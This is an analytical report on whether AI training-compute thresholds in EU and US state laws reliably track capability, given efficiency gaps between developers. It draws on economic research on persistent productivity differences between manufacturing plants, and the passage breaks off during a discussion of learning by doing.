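# Efficiency Gaps Between AI Developers and the Reliability of Training-Compute Thresholds

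## How compute thresholds work and what they assume

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on how much arithmetic went into training an artificial intelligence model. Developers of models above the cutoff have duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents to a regulator, that mostly don't apply to developers of models below it. The European Union set its main threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher.

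Legislators who set compute thresholds worry about what models can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. These abilities are hard to test, but the arithmetic used in training is easy to count, so the count serves as a capability proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what a model can do. This works only if developers get roughly the same ability out of the same amount of arithmetic. Economists have found that firms within one industry often get very different output from the same inputs, sometimes for years, so this assumption may not hold for AI developers.

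### Counting the operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second, but people often confuse the two. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, defines FLOPs as operations "per second" and then uses the figures as totals.

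One way to estimate training compute is to start from the hardware. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying the weekly figure by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives an upper bound on training compute, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

The other way starts from the model itself. For the language models that dominate the field, a good approximation is:

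training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads during training. The six comes from what happens to each token. The model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about twice as much again, so 4 FLOP. (In "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, only the active parameters enter the sum.)

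Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. About 32,000 A100 chips running at peak speed could do this much computation in a week. If the developer trains the same model on twice as much text, the estimate rises to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

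The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give much the same reason for choosing this measure. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the number of training examples, so it combines both in a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also calls it an "imperfect proxy."

Deciding which training to count is harder. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it further by fine-tuning it on narrower data and by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, mainly because the research linking compute to performance deals with pretraining compute, which leaves no empirical basis for a cumulative total. They add that the later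 stages usually use only about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and up to about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of, and that re-counting after every adjustment would be burdensome.

Those percentages date from before developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning (RL), and lawmakers chose to count more than the original training run anyway. The recital that explains the EU rule counts everything done to improve the model before release, including "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The three American states count the original run plus any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. The shortcut above therefore gives only part of the legal total, and the more compute a developer uses for RL, the more it must rely on its hardware records. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there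 is no agreed standard for measuring compute.

### Why more computation buys more ability

Researchers have found that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls along a smooth and predictable curve as they train larger models on more text. These regularities, called scaling laws, have held over many orders of magnitude. Each further cut in loss takes a multiple of the previous compute, which is why developers talk about compute in powers of ten.

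Lower loss tends to come with better performance on tasks people care about, such as answering exam questions or writing programs, but the relationship is loose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its smaller versions scored near zero on an arithmetic test, but the score jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring rather than a sudden change in the model. This may not matter much to a regulator, since a model that gets a weapon recipe exactly right poses a different problem from one that gets it almost right.

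According to Heim and Koessler, training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is tight. Better techniques applied after pretraining can also improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They conclude that compute is a "very crude" proxy for risk but still think it is the best first filter available. Developers know how much compute they will use before training starts, because they have to plan and pay for the run. Cloud companies can check the amount without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost. By Heim and Koessler's rather optimistic estimate, renting chips for a final training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold does not affect university labs or most start-ups.

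They insist that compute should only decide which models get a closer look, and that tests of those models should decide what happens next. If the threshold wrongly includes a model, its developer has to do some extra paperwork and testing, but a model it wrongly leaves out may never be examined further.

### The lines now in law

The United States set the first threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to notify the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations, to share the results of "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour), and to report how they were protecting the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. The Secretary of Commerce could redefine which models were covered. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025, and the order his administration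 issued in June 2026 sets up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. According to CSIS, the 10^26 threshold remains the reference point for most state bills.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The lower tier covers technical documentation and copyright, and starts at around 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language or that generate images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure as typical of training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, which would be about 17 trillion tokens by the formula above.

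Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act provides two routes into the upper tier, which is for models "with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria for designation, listed in an annex, include the number of parameters, the amount and quality of the data, the model's capabilities and its market reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users.

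In Europe, providers can contest the presumption that applies when a model crosses the compute threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). They must still notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or expecting to cross it, and document their compute estimate and method, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. They must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

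The Commission has also made it harder to undercount compute. A provider who shrinks a large model, by distillation (training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs) or by storing its parameters at lower precision, must also count the original model's compute. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

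#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, combines a compute test with a revenue test. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains one or starts to. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

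Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger. Large frontier developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how they test for and guard against catastrophic risk, follow it, review it every year, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Revenue does not substitute for compute, so a company with $10 billion in sales has no duties under this scheme if its largest training run used 9 × 10^25 operations.

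New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and then negotiated a rewrite, which became law on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The main change, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, was to replace the original's compute-based definition of large developers with California's $500 million revenue test. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) now match California's almost word for word. New York allows less time than California to report an incident, 72 hours, and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years with a new office in the state's financial regulator.

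Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as using the same regulatory template and thresholds. Illinois is also the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to check their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These audits begin in 2028 under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

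The laws differ most in how easily anyone can move the line.

| Law | Line | Compute that counts | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | All work to improve the model before release, including synthetic data | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Original run plus later fine-tuning, RL and material changes | The Legislature; the Department of Technology advises yearly from January 2027 |
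| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | As in California | The Legislature; the new office may recommend updates yearly from January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | As in California | The General Assembly; the state emergency agency may recommend updates yearly from January 2029 |

The Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, France and Germany have pressed it to raise the threshold. By April 2026 it had not committed to a change. In California, late amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation who was covered and left only the annual advice to the Legislature, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Under the statute, the advisers must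 consider whether a developer can tell in advance that it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute thresholds do very well on these criteria. A separate instruction, to keep the definition at the frontier of AI development, covers whether it picks out the right models.

Europe's threshold is a tenth of the American states', so it covers many more models. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Both counts are probably low, since developers often don't disclose their compute figures.

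### The assumption inside the number

The European Parliament's researchers write that the AI Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities" (European Parliamentary Research Service, in *AI Act* (2025)). To get from a compute figure to a capability, one more quantity has to come in:

effective compute = efficiency × training compute

A developer's efficiency here is a compute factor, meaning how many times as much compute a reference developer would need to match that developer's model. The reference developer's own efficiency is 1 by definition. A developer with an efficiency of 3 can use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would take the reference developer 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

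Suppose lawmakers set a legal threshold at 10^25 FLOP because the reference developer's models become worrying there. Developer A has an efficiency of 3 and developer B an efficiency of one half (both figures are invented). A's models reach the worrying level at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so any model A trains with between that amount and 10^25 FLOP is a missed model, one that falls below the threshold although it can do what the threshold was meant to catch. B's models reach the worrying level only at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so any model B trains with between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP is a swept-in model, one that carries the legal duties without the capability that would justify them.

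More generally, a threshold of T corresponds to an effective compute of e × T for a developer with efficiency e. If efficiencies range from e_low to e_high, the effective compute at the threshold varies by a factor of e_high ÷ e_low. The threshold corresponds to a single capability level only if that ratio is close to 1. A gap of 20 percent would hardly matter, because the compute used in training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. A threefold gap equals nine or ten months of that growth, long enough for a regulator to be looking at the wrong generation of models.

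The formula for effective compute is a simplification. Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute is defined only relative to a chosen measure of performance, and that researchers disagree about which measure to use and at what stage of a model's life to apply it. A developer might be much more efficient than its rivals on programming tasks and no more efficient on everything else. Efficiency gains may also vary with scale, so that a technique that doubles the effective compute of a small training run adds much less to a large one.

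Even so, the assumption has some basis. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to dodge because, for a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer that cuts its compute ends up with a weaker model. That is a fair description of one company at one time. But a threshold has to compare companies, and the argument doesn't cover companies with different architectures and algorithms.

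### Drift and gaps

Discussions of compute thresholds usually do mention efficiency, but mostly one half of the problem. It helps to split a developer's efficiency in two:

efficiency = shared level of the whole field × the developer's own advantage over the field

The first term, shared algorithmic progress, rises over time as researchers publish better methods and everyone adopts them. As it rises, a model trained with a fixed amount of compute becomes more capable, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that estimated the gain as equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. If that rate had held, three years would bring four doublings, or a factor of sixteen. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP when President Biden signed his order in October 2023 would have needed about 6 × 10^24 by October 2026,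 which is below the European threshold and even further below the American ones.

Regulators can in principle correct for drift by updating the threshold, but it is hard to decide whether to raise or lower it. To keep it at the same level of capability, they should lower it as methods improve. But a lower threshold also covers more small companies, which Heim and Koessler note is an argument for raising it instead. Cheaper chips are another reason to raise it. The AI Act tells the Commission to take account of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware efficiency is confused, because cheaper chips let more developers afford large amounts of compute without making each FLOP add more capability.

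The second term is the efficiency gap, the difference in efficiency between developers at one moment. Changing the threshold's value will not remove it. If the regulator lowers the threshold from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to cover all of A's worrying models, the new threshold will also cover every harmless model that B trains between 3.3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and many of the reference developer's harmless models. Raising the threshold to exempt B's harmless models would miss more of A's worrying models. Tying the threshold to the largest training run in the world, an automatic rule that Heim and Koessler mention as an option, would have the same problem.

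Efficiency gaps between developers are easily confused with drift, the field's improvement over time, because a lead in time produces a gap. If the field doubles its efficiency every nine months, a developer nine months ahead is twice as efficient as the rest. Once its methods leak or others rediscover them, the gap shrinks and the improvement becomes part of the drift. The two need different evidence. Comparing the best models of 2023 with the best of 2026 gives a rate of drift, which could be very fast even if all developers were equally efficient at any given time. Finding a gap requires comparing developers in the same months.

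Most of the provisions for updating these laws, including the Commission's power to amend the figure and the Californian advisers' task of keeping the definition in line with the frontier, are meant to keep the thresholds current as the technology changes. Only the European power to designate a particular model, and a provider's matching right to contest the presumption, deal with a developer that is unusually good or bad at using its compute. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed. Until it passes such legislation, Californian officials cannot apply SB 53 to a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

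## How much productivity differs between firms, and for how long

For decades, governments have collected records of what each factory shipped, how many hours its staff worked, and what it spent on machinery, energy and materials. Economists have used these records to measure how much more one producer gets from the same inputs than another, which a regulator would also need to know about AI developers. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, surveyed this research and reported that it had almost always found large and lasting differences, even between plants in the same narrow industry.

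### The part that inputs don't explain

The simplest measure of productivity is output divided by one input, usually labour. It is easy to misread, because a plant with more machines will produce more per worker even if its managers are no better than anyone else's. Economists therefore often prefer total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. It comes from a production function, an equation relating what a plant makes to what it uses:

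output = A × F(capital, labour, materials)

F is the same for every plant in the industry. A is TFP, the part of output that the measured inputs don't account for. Syverson calls this residual "in some ways a measure of our ignorance".

To get A from a plant's accounts, a researcher has to choose a form for F. The usual choice, known as Cobb-Douglas, gives:

TFP = output ÷ (capital^a × labour^b × materials^c)

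The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If a is 0.2, then 10 percent more capital yields about 2 percent more output. If plants minimize their costs, and doubling every input doubles output, each exponent equals its input's share of total cost.

Two hypothetical saw-blade plants each spend $2 million a year on capital, $3 million on labour and $5 million on materials, so the exponents are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the denominator is 2^0.2 × 3^0.3 × 5^0.5, or about 3.57. Plant A ships $18 million worth of blades and plant B ships $12 million, so A's TFP is 5.04 and B's is 3.36. These levels mean nothing by themselves because they depend on the units, but their ratio shows that A gets 1.5 times as much output as B from identical inputs.

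If B doubles its machinery and changes nothing else, its output rises by a factor of 2^0.2, about 15 percent, to $13.8 million. Output per worker also rises by 15 percent, but B's TFP is still 3.36 because the increase comes entirely from the added machinery.

A developer's efficiency plays the same role in the formula for effective compute as A does in the production function, but the economists' ratios don't apply directly to AI. A compute threshold counts only one input, and the capability a developer gets from each FLOP also depends on its data, its engineers and its earlier experiments. Capability per FLOP is therefore more like output per worker than TFP, and output per worker differs more between firms than TFP does.

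TFP also compares what two plants make from the same inputs, whereas a compute factor compares the inputs needed for the same result. The two ratios are equal if output grows in proportion to input. If returns diminish, as they do for compute, the input ratio is larger. For example, if output grew with the square root of compute, a rival would need 2.25 times as much compute to match a developer that got 1.5 times as much output from the same compute. Nobody can do this conversion exactly, because capability has no natural unit like tonnes or dollars, but diminishing returns suggest that the factory ratios would underestimate compute factors.

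### The size of the gaps

The best-known figures come from American manufacturing. *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion* (Syverson 2003) sorted about 200,000 plants from the 1977 Census of Manufactures into several hundred industries, some as narrow as saw blades. In a later survey, Syverson put the average 90–10 ratio for TFP in these industries at 1.92, so the plant at the 90th percentile made almost twice as much as the plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs. For value added (sales minus the cost of materials) per worker, the 90–10 ratio was over 4 to 1, and the 95–5 ratio was over 7 to 1.

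The gap varies a good deal across industries. Economists measure it in natural logarithms, which turn a ratio into a difference. The average 90–10 gap in log TFP was 0.651, a ratio of 1.92 (e^0.651), and the standard deviation across industries was 0.173. An industry one standard deviation above the average therefore had a 90–10 ratio of about 2.3.

The gaps look bigger in poorer countries, though the figures don't agree. In a 2017 lecture that the Becker Friedman Institute wrote up, Syverson gave the ratio as 3 to 1 in China and 5 to 1 in India. His earlier survey put both countries above 5 to 1, citing work by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow. The December 2008 version of their study, *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, reports 5.0 for India in 1994 and 4.9 for China in 2005. The Chinese figure of 3 may come from another dataset, but 4.9 is the better one to use because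 its method is documented.

Hsieh and Klenow got 3.3 when they applied the same method to American data from 1997, so their 5 is not directly comparable with Syverson's 1.92. Part of the difference in results arises because they compare value added with capital and labour, whereas Syverson also counts energy and materials as inputs. If materials cost half of sales, a plant that gets 10 percent more sales from the same inputs has 20 percent more value added, so measuring value added makes every gap larger.

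The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How does productivity vary by establishment?* (2024) reports that in 2021 a plant at the 75th percentile of its industry had on average about 1.7 times the TFP of a plant at the 25th, and about 2.6 times the output per hour. *Dispersion in Dispersion* (2021), by Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, who developed these statistics, also compares plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles. Its gaps for 1997 to 2016 correspond to ratios of about 2.9 for TFP and 5.9 for output per hour.

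| Producers | What the ratio compares | 90–10 ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US plants, 1977 | TFP, with materials and energy as inputs | 1.92 | Syverson |
| US plants, 1977 | Value added per worker | over 4 | Syverson |
| US plants, 1997–2016 | TFP, with materials and energy as inputs | 2.9 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| US plants, 1997–2016 | Sales per hour worked | 5.9 | Cunningham and colleagues |
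| US plants, 1997 | TFP, from value added | 3.3 | Hsieh and Klenow |
| Chinese firms, 2005 | TFP, from value added | 4.9 | Hsieh and Klenow |
| Indian plants, 1994 | TFP, from value added | 5.0 | Hsieh and Klenow |

The studies use different industry definitions and weights, so the rise from 1.92 to 2.9 is not a clean measure of change. Cunningham and colleagues gave extra weight to small plants, which the annual survey samples at a low rate, and found smaller gaps when larger plants counted for more.

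Training compute grows fourfold a year. If developers' compute factors differed as much as American plants' TFP, the gap would equal six to nine months of that growth. If they differed as much as the plants' output per hour, it would equal about fifteen months.

Obvious features such as size, age and location explain little of the variation in productivity among American plants, so they would do little to help regulators identify efficient firms. Cunningham and colleagues found that a plant's size accounts for about 0.4 percent of the variation in TFP within industries, its age for 0.1 percent and its state for 0.6 percent. Hsieh and Klenow found that ownership, age, size and region together explain less than 5 percent of the variation they measured in India and less than 10 percent in China.

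### How long a lead lasts

To measure persistence, economists compare each plant's lead over its industry in one year with its lead the year before:

lead this year = ρ × lead last year + new shocks

The lead is the logarithm of the plant's TFP relative to the industry average. The persistence coefficient ρ is the share of that lead that remains a year later. Typical estimates of ρ are 0.6 to 0.8, according to Syverson's survey.

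If no new shocks arrive, a share ρ^t of the lead is left after t years. The half-life is the value of t at which ρ^t equals 0.5, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

half-life = ln 0.5 ÷ ln ρ

The half-life of a plant's lead in log productivity is 1.4 years if ρ, the share of the lead that remains after a year, is 0.6, and 3.1 years if ρ is 0.8. Halving a lead in logs means taking the square root of the productivity ratio, so a plant three times as productive as the average would be about 1.7 times as productive after one half-life and 1.3 times after two.

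The gaps in an industry can persist even when the half-life is short. New shocks push some plants ahead while earlier leaders slip back, so the 90–10 ratio can stay the same for decades while the plants at the top change. This turnover is a problem for a regulator, who could handle a stable ranking by keeping a list of the unusually efficient firms.

The range of 0.6 to 0.8 is less certain than it looks. Syverson cites two studies for it, one of them by Árpád Ábrahám and Kirk White. *The Dynamics of Plant-Level Productivity in U.S. Manufacturing* (2006), which appears to be an earlier version of that study, estimated an average of only 0.37 to 0.41, which implies a half-life of eight or nine months.

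Ábrahám and White's ρ is probably lower because they gave each plant its own normal level of productivity. They followed American plants from 1976 to 1999, and their ρ measures how fast a plant returns to its own normal level after a good or bad year. That level never fades in their model, and for a good plant it may be well above the industry average. A regression that leaves it out combines the permanent advantage with the temporary one and gets a higher ρ. Ábrahám and White could also estimate ρ only for the 19,552 plants, out of 191,200, that had more than 15 years of records, and estimates from records that short tend to be too low.

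Other evidence suggests that some leads last much longer. Ábrahám and White cite a 16-year study of textile plants by Douglas Dwyer that found a half-life of roughly 10 to 20 years. At that rate, half or more of a plant's lead would remain after ten years, compared with about a tenth if ρ were 0.8 and nothing else affected it. Baily and colleagues (1992) also found well-managed American manufacturing plants that remained among the most productive for long periods, although persistence had weakened by the 1980s. Klenow (2022), in a lecture on this literature, listed the persistence of revenue-based TFP gaps among its five main facts.

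So a single value of ρ roughly summarizes two processes. Part of a typical lead disappears within a year or two, and part lasts a decade or more. Which part is larger in AI depends on why the leads exist, which is a separate question from how big they are.

### What is left after the objections

TFP is a residual, so every mistake in measuring inputs and output ends up in it. Economists have worked hard to find out how much of the measured gap between firms is real.

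Most of these studies measure revenue per unit of input, because statistical agencies usually know how much money a plant took in but not how many units it made. A plant that can charge more because it has no competitor nearby will therefore look more productive. In Hsieh and Klenow's model, efficient plants expand and cut their prices until every plant earns the same revenue per unit of input, so any gap in revenue-based TFP is a sign that something, such as cheap state loans for favoured firms, keeps inputs from moving. On that reading, the Chinese and Indian ratios of 5 to 1 reflect misplaced capital and labour more than differences in manufacturing ability.

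Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson measured physical productivity in industries whose products are close to commodities, such as cardboard boxes, white bread and sugar, for which the census records physical quantities. They found wider gaps in physical productivity than in revenue productivity. Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, explains that efficient producers in these industries charge lower prices, so revenue hides some of their advantage. The physical measure is better for a comparison with AI, because lawmakers worry about what a model can do, not what its developer can charge for it.

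Input quality is harder to account for. If one plant has more skilled workers and the researcher counts only hours, the extra skill shows up as TFP. Hsieh and Klenow measured labour first by the wage bill, assuming that better workers earn more, and then by the number of employees. With the second measure, the estimated gains from moving workers and capital to better uses fell slightly, from 30.5 to 25.6 percent in China and from 59.2 to 57.4 percent in India. Hsieh and Klenow had expected the wage bill to absorb some of the differences between plants, but it widened them. This comparison is only a partial test, because wages may also reflect profits that a plant shares with its staff.

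Unmeasured differences in input quality make it harder for economists to tell how good a plant's methods are, but they matter less to the comparison with compute thresholds. If an AI developer gets more from each FLOP because it has better data, a threshold is just as inaccurate for its models as it would be if the advantage came from a better algorithm.

Measurement error could also inflate the gaps. A plant that reports in dollars when the form asks for thousands will look far more productive than it is. Census staff correct such errors and fill in missing entries. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared the corrected American data with the original reports and found far more dispersion in the originals. Even after they cut off the extreme values, a standard measure of how well the economy allocates its inputs was about 5 times higher in the corrected data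 in 2002 and 2007, and 50 times higher in 2012.

This result means that some of the apparent difference between America and other countries may come from how thoroughly each statistical office cleans its records. It also means that the American ratios depend on how census staff fill in missing data, which they do with methods designed to give accurate totals. Cunningham and colleagues point to studies suggesting that these methods make measured dispersion too low. The raw reports would show more dispersion, but a good part of it would come from typing errors, so neither version gives the exact size of the gap.

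Random error makes productivity gaps look wider than they are, but also shorter-lived. A mistake in one year's figures usually doesn't recur the next year, so it looks like a lead that vanished. If a fifth of the measured variation were random error, a true persistence (ρ) of 0.9 would appear as 0.72.

Less productive plants are more likely to close, so the records at any moment leave out many of the worst performers, and productivity varies less among the survivors than among all the plants that opened. But in the commodity-like industries, according to Syverson, a change in demand for a plant's product affected its chance of survival four times as much as an equal change in its physical productivity. An inefficient plant with loyal customers can therefore stay open for a long time.

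Competition can narrow these gaps, as Syverson found in ready-mixed concrete. The product is nearly the same everywhere and too expensive to haul far, so he could compare many separate local markets within one industry. Where there was more construction, and therefore more concrete plants close together, the least productive plants were better, average productivity was higher and the spread was smaller. Comparing manufacturing industries, he also found smaller gaps where customers could switch suppliers easily.

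The gap is smaller in such industries, but it does not disappear. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found a standard deviation of about 0.22 in the logarithm of physical productivity for their dozen or so near-identical products, as Hsieh and Klenow report. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, the 90–10 ratio is about 1.75. Prices and product differences can't explain this gap, though input quality might explain some of it. A ratio of 1.75 seems a cautious figure for mature industries, while the ratios of 3 to 5 seem to include a lot besides skill.

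### Whether the gaps are widening

Official US statistics show a modest increase in productivity gaps. In the average manufacturing industry, the 75–25 ratio for TFP rose from about 1.6 in 1987 to 1.7 in 2021, and the ratio for output per hour rose from 2.3 to 2.6. With larger plants weighted more heavily, the TFP ratio rose only from 1.58 to 1.63. The ratios also fluctuate from year to year, partly because the sample of plants changes, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns against reading much into short-term movements.

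Most of the widening has happened at the top. Between 1997 and 2016, according to Cunningham and colleagues, the ratio between the 99th and 90th percentiles of TFP grew by about half, while the 75–25 ratio grew by about a tenth and the gap between the 10th percentile and the least productive plants did not trend upward. On average over the period, the plant at the 99th percentile was about 2.4 times as productive as the plant at the 90th. The largest AI models are trained by a handful of firms at the leading edge of their field, so the top of the distribution may be a better guide to them than the middle.

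Economists still disagree about what caused the rise. Part of it may reflect leading firms charging higher prices relative to their costs, which would raise their revenue productivity without making them more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think measurement error is unlikely to explain the rise, because other researchers found the same trend for labour productivity in separate administrative records. All of this evidence comes from one sector of one country. The Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* has so far added only retail, for which it reports output per hour but not TFP.

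Productivity gaps also seem to widen and narrow with waves of innovation. In research that Cunningham (2022) summarises and extends, Foster and co-authors found that a surge of new firms into an industry widens the gaps for a time, as companies try different approaches and some fail. The gaps then narrow and productivity growth picks up. The pattern is stronger in high-tech industries. If AI follows this pattern, gaps between developers should be unusually wide while new companies are still entering and trying out methods, which is also when lawmakers have been choosing their thresholds.

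## Why productivity gaps last

Part of a typical productivity lead lasts for a decade or more, even though a firm that gets half as much as a competitor from the same inputs has a strong incentive to learn and copy the competitor's methods. Economists have found several reasons why firms often don't or can't do this, and most of them could apply to companies that train AI models.

### Management practices

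Bad management is an obvious possible cause, but this is hard to prove because successful firms may be able to afford better managers. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem with a randomized experiment. They recruited 17 family-run firms that wove cotton fabric near Mumbai. The firms had 28 plants in total and averaged about 270 employees. A consulting company scored the plants on 38 practices that are routine in American, European and Japanese factories, such as servicing machines before they break down and keeping track of stock. The plants already had much of the information they needed. Before the experiment, 93 percent of the plants assigned to the full treatment recorded quality defects, but only 29 percent monitored them daily, and none had a standard way of acting on the records.

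The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at each plant in the experiment and gave every plant recommendations. They then spent four more months in the treatment plants only, helping managers carry out the recommendations. Use of the 38 practices rose by 38 percentage points in the treatment plants and by 12 points in the control plants. Output in the treatment plants rose by 9.4 percent relative to the control plants, and TFP rose by 16.6 percent. The changes added about $325,000 a year to each plant's profits. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, the consulting cost $75,000 per treatment plant at a discounted rate and would have cost around $250,000 at full price, so it would have paid for itself within a year at either price.

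Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some owners had never heard of the practices, and others didn't believe they would help. But not knowing what to do was evidently only part of the problem, because the control plants also received a list of recommendations and adopted only about a third as much as the plants that had consultants on the factory floor.

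The gain was also small compared with the gaps between firms. Hsieh and Klenow's 90–10 ratio for India was 5, and a gain of 16.6 percent covers about a tenth of that gap on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is rough because the two studies calculate TFP differently. In the United States, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to survey about 35,000 factories in each of two waves, for 2010 and 2015. In *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019), they estimate that differences in management account for about 22 percent of the 90–10 gap. Research spending accounts for about as much, and information technology for a little over half as much. Together with workers' skills, these factors account for about 44 percent of the gap, and the rest is unexplained.

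*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes the researchers' return to the Indian plants in 2017. The treatment plants had dropped some of the new practices, but so had the control plants, and the treatment's estimated effect on the use of these practices was still about 20 percentage points. The researchers could not afford to collect output data again, so they estimated labour productivity from the number of looms per worker. By that measure the treated firms were about 35 percent ahead. With only 17 firms, this estimate could be far off, but it gives no sign that the lead had disappeared.

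The treated firms had copied the new practices to their other plants. Firms copied almost nothing from each other, although they were all in the same business around the same city, and the researchers found no control firm that said it had learned from a treated one. When treatment plants dropped a practice, the most common reason was that a new plant manager had arrived.

Practices don't always spread, even within one company. In the American survey, about 40 percent of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm.

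### Learning by doing

Firms become more productive as they gain experience making a product. Lockheed needed more than a million hours of labour for each of its first few L-1011 TriStar airliners. That figure had halved by the 30th plane and halved again by the 100th, according to a study by Lanier Benkard that Syverson surveys.

Improvement of this kind slows down as experience accumulates. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed a car assembly plant as it started up new models. According to NBER's summary, *Learning by Doing* (2012), they found that the defect rate halved with each tenfold increase in the number of cars built. Under that rule, a head start wears off. A plant that had built 10,000 cars would have half the defect rate of a rival that had built 1,000. After each built another 90,000, their totals would be 100,000 and 91,000,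 and their defect rates would differ by only about 3 percent.

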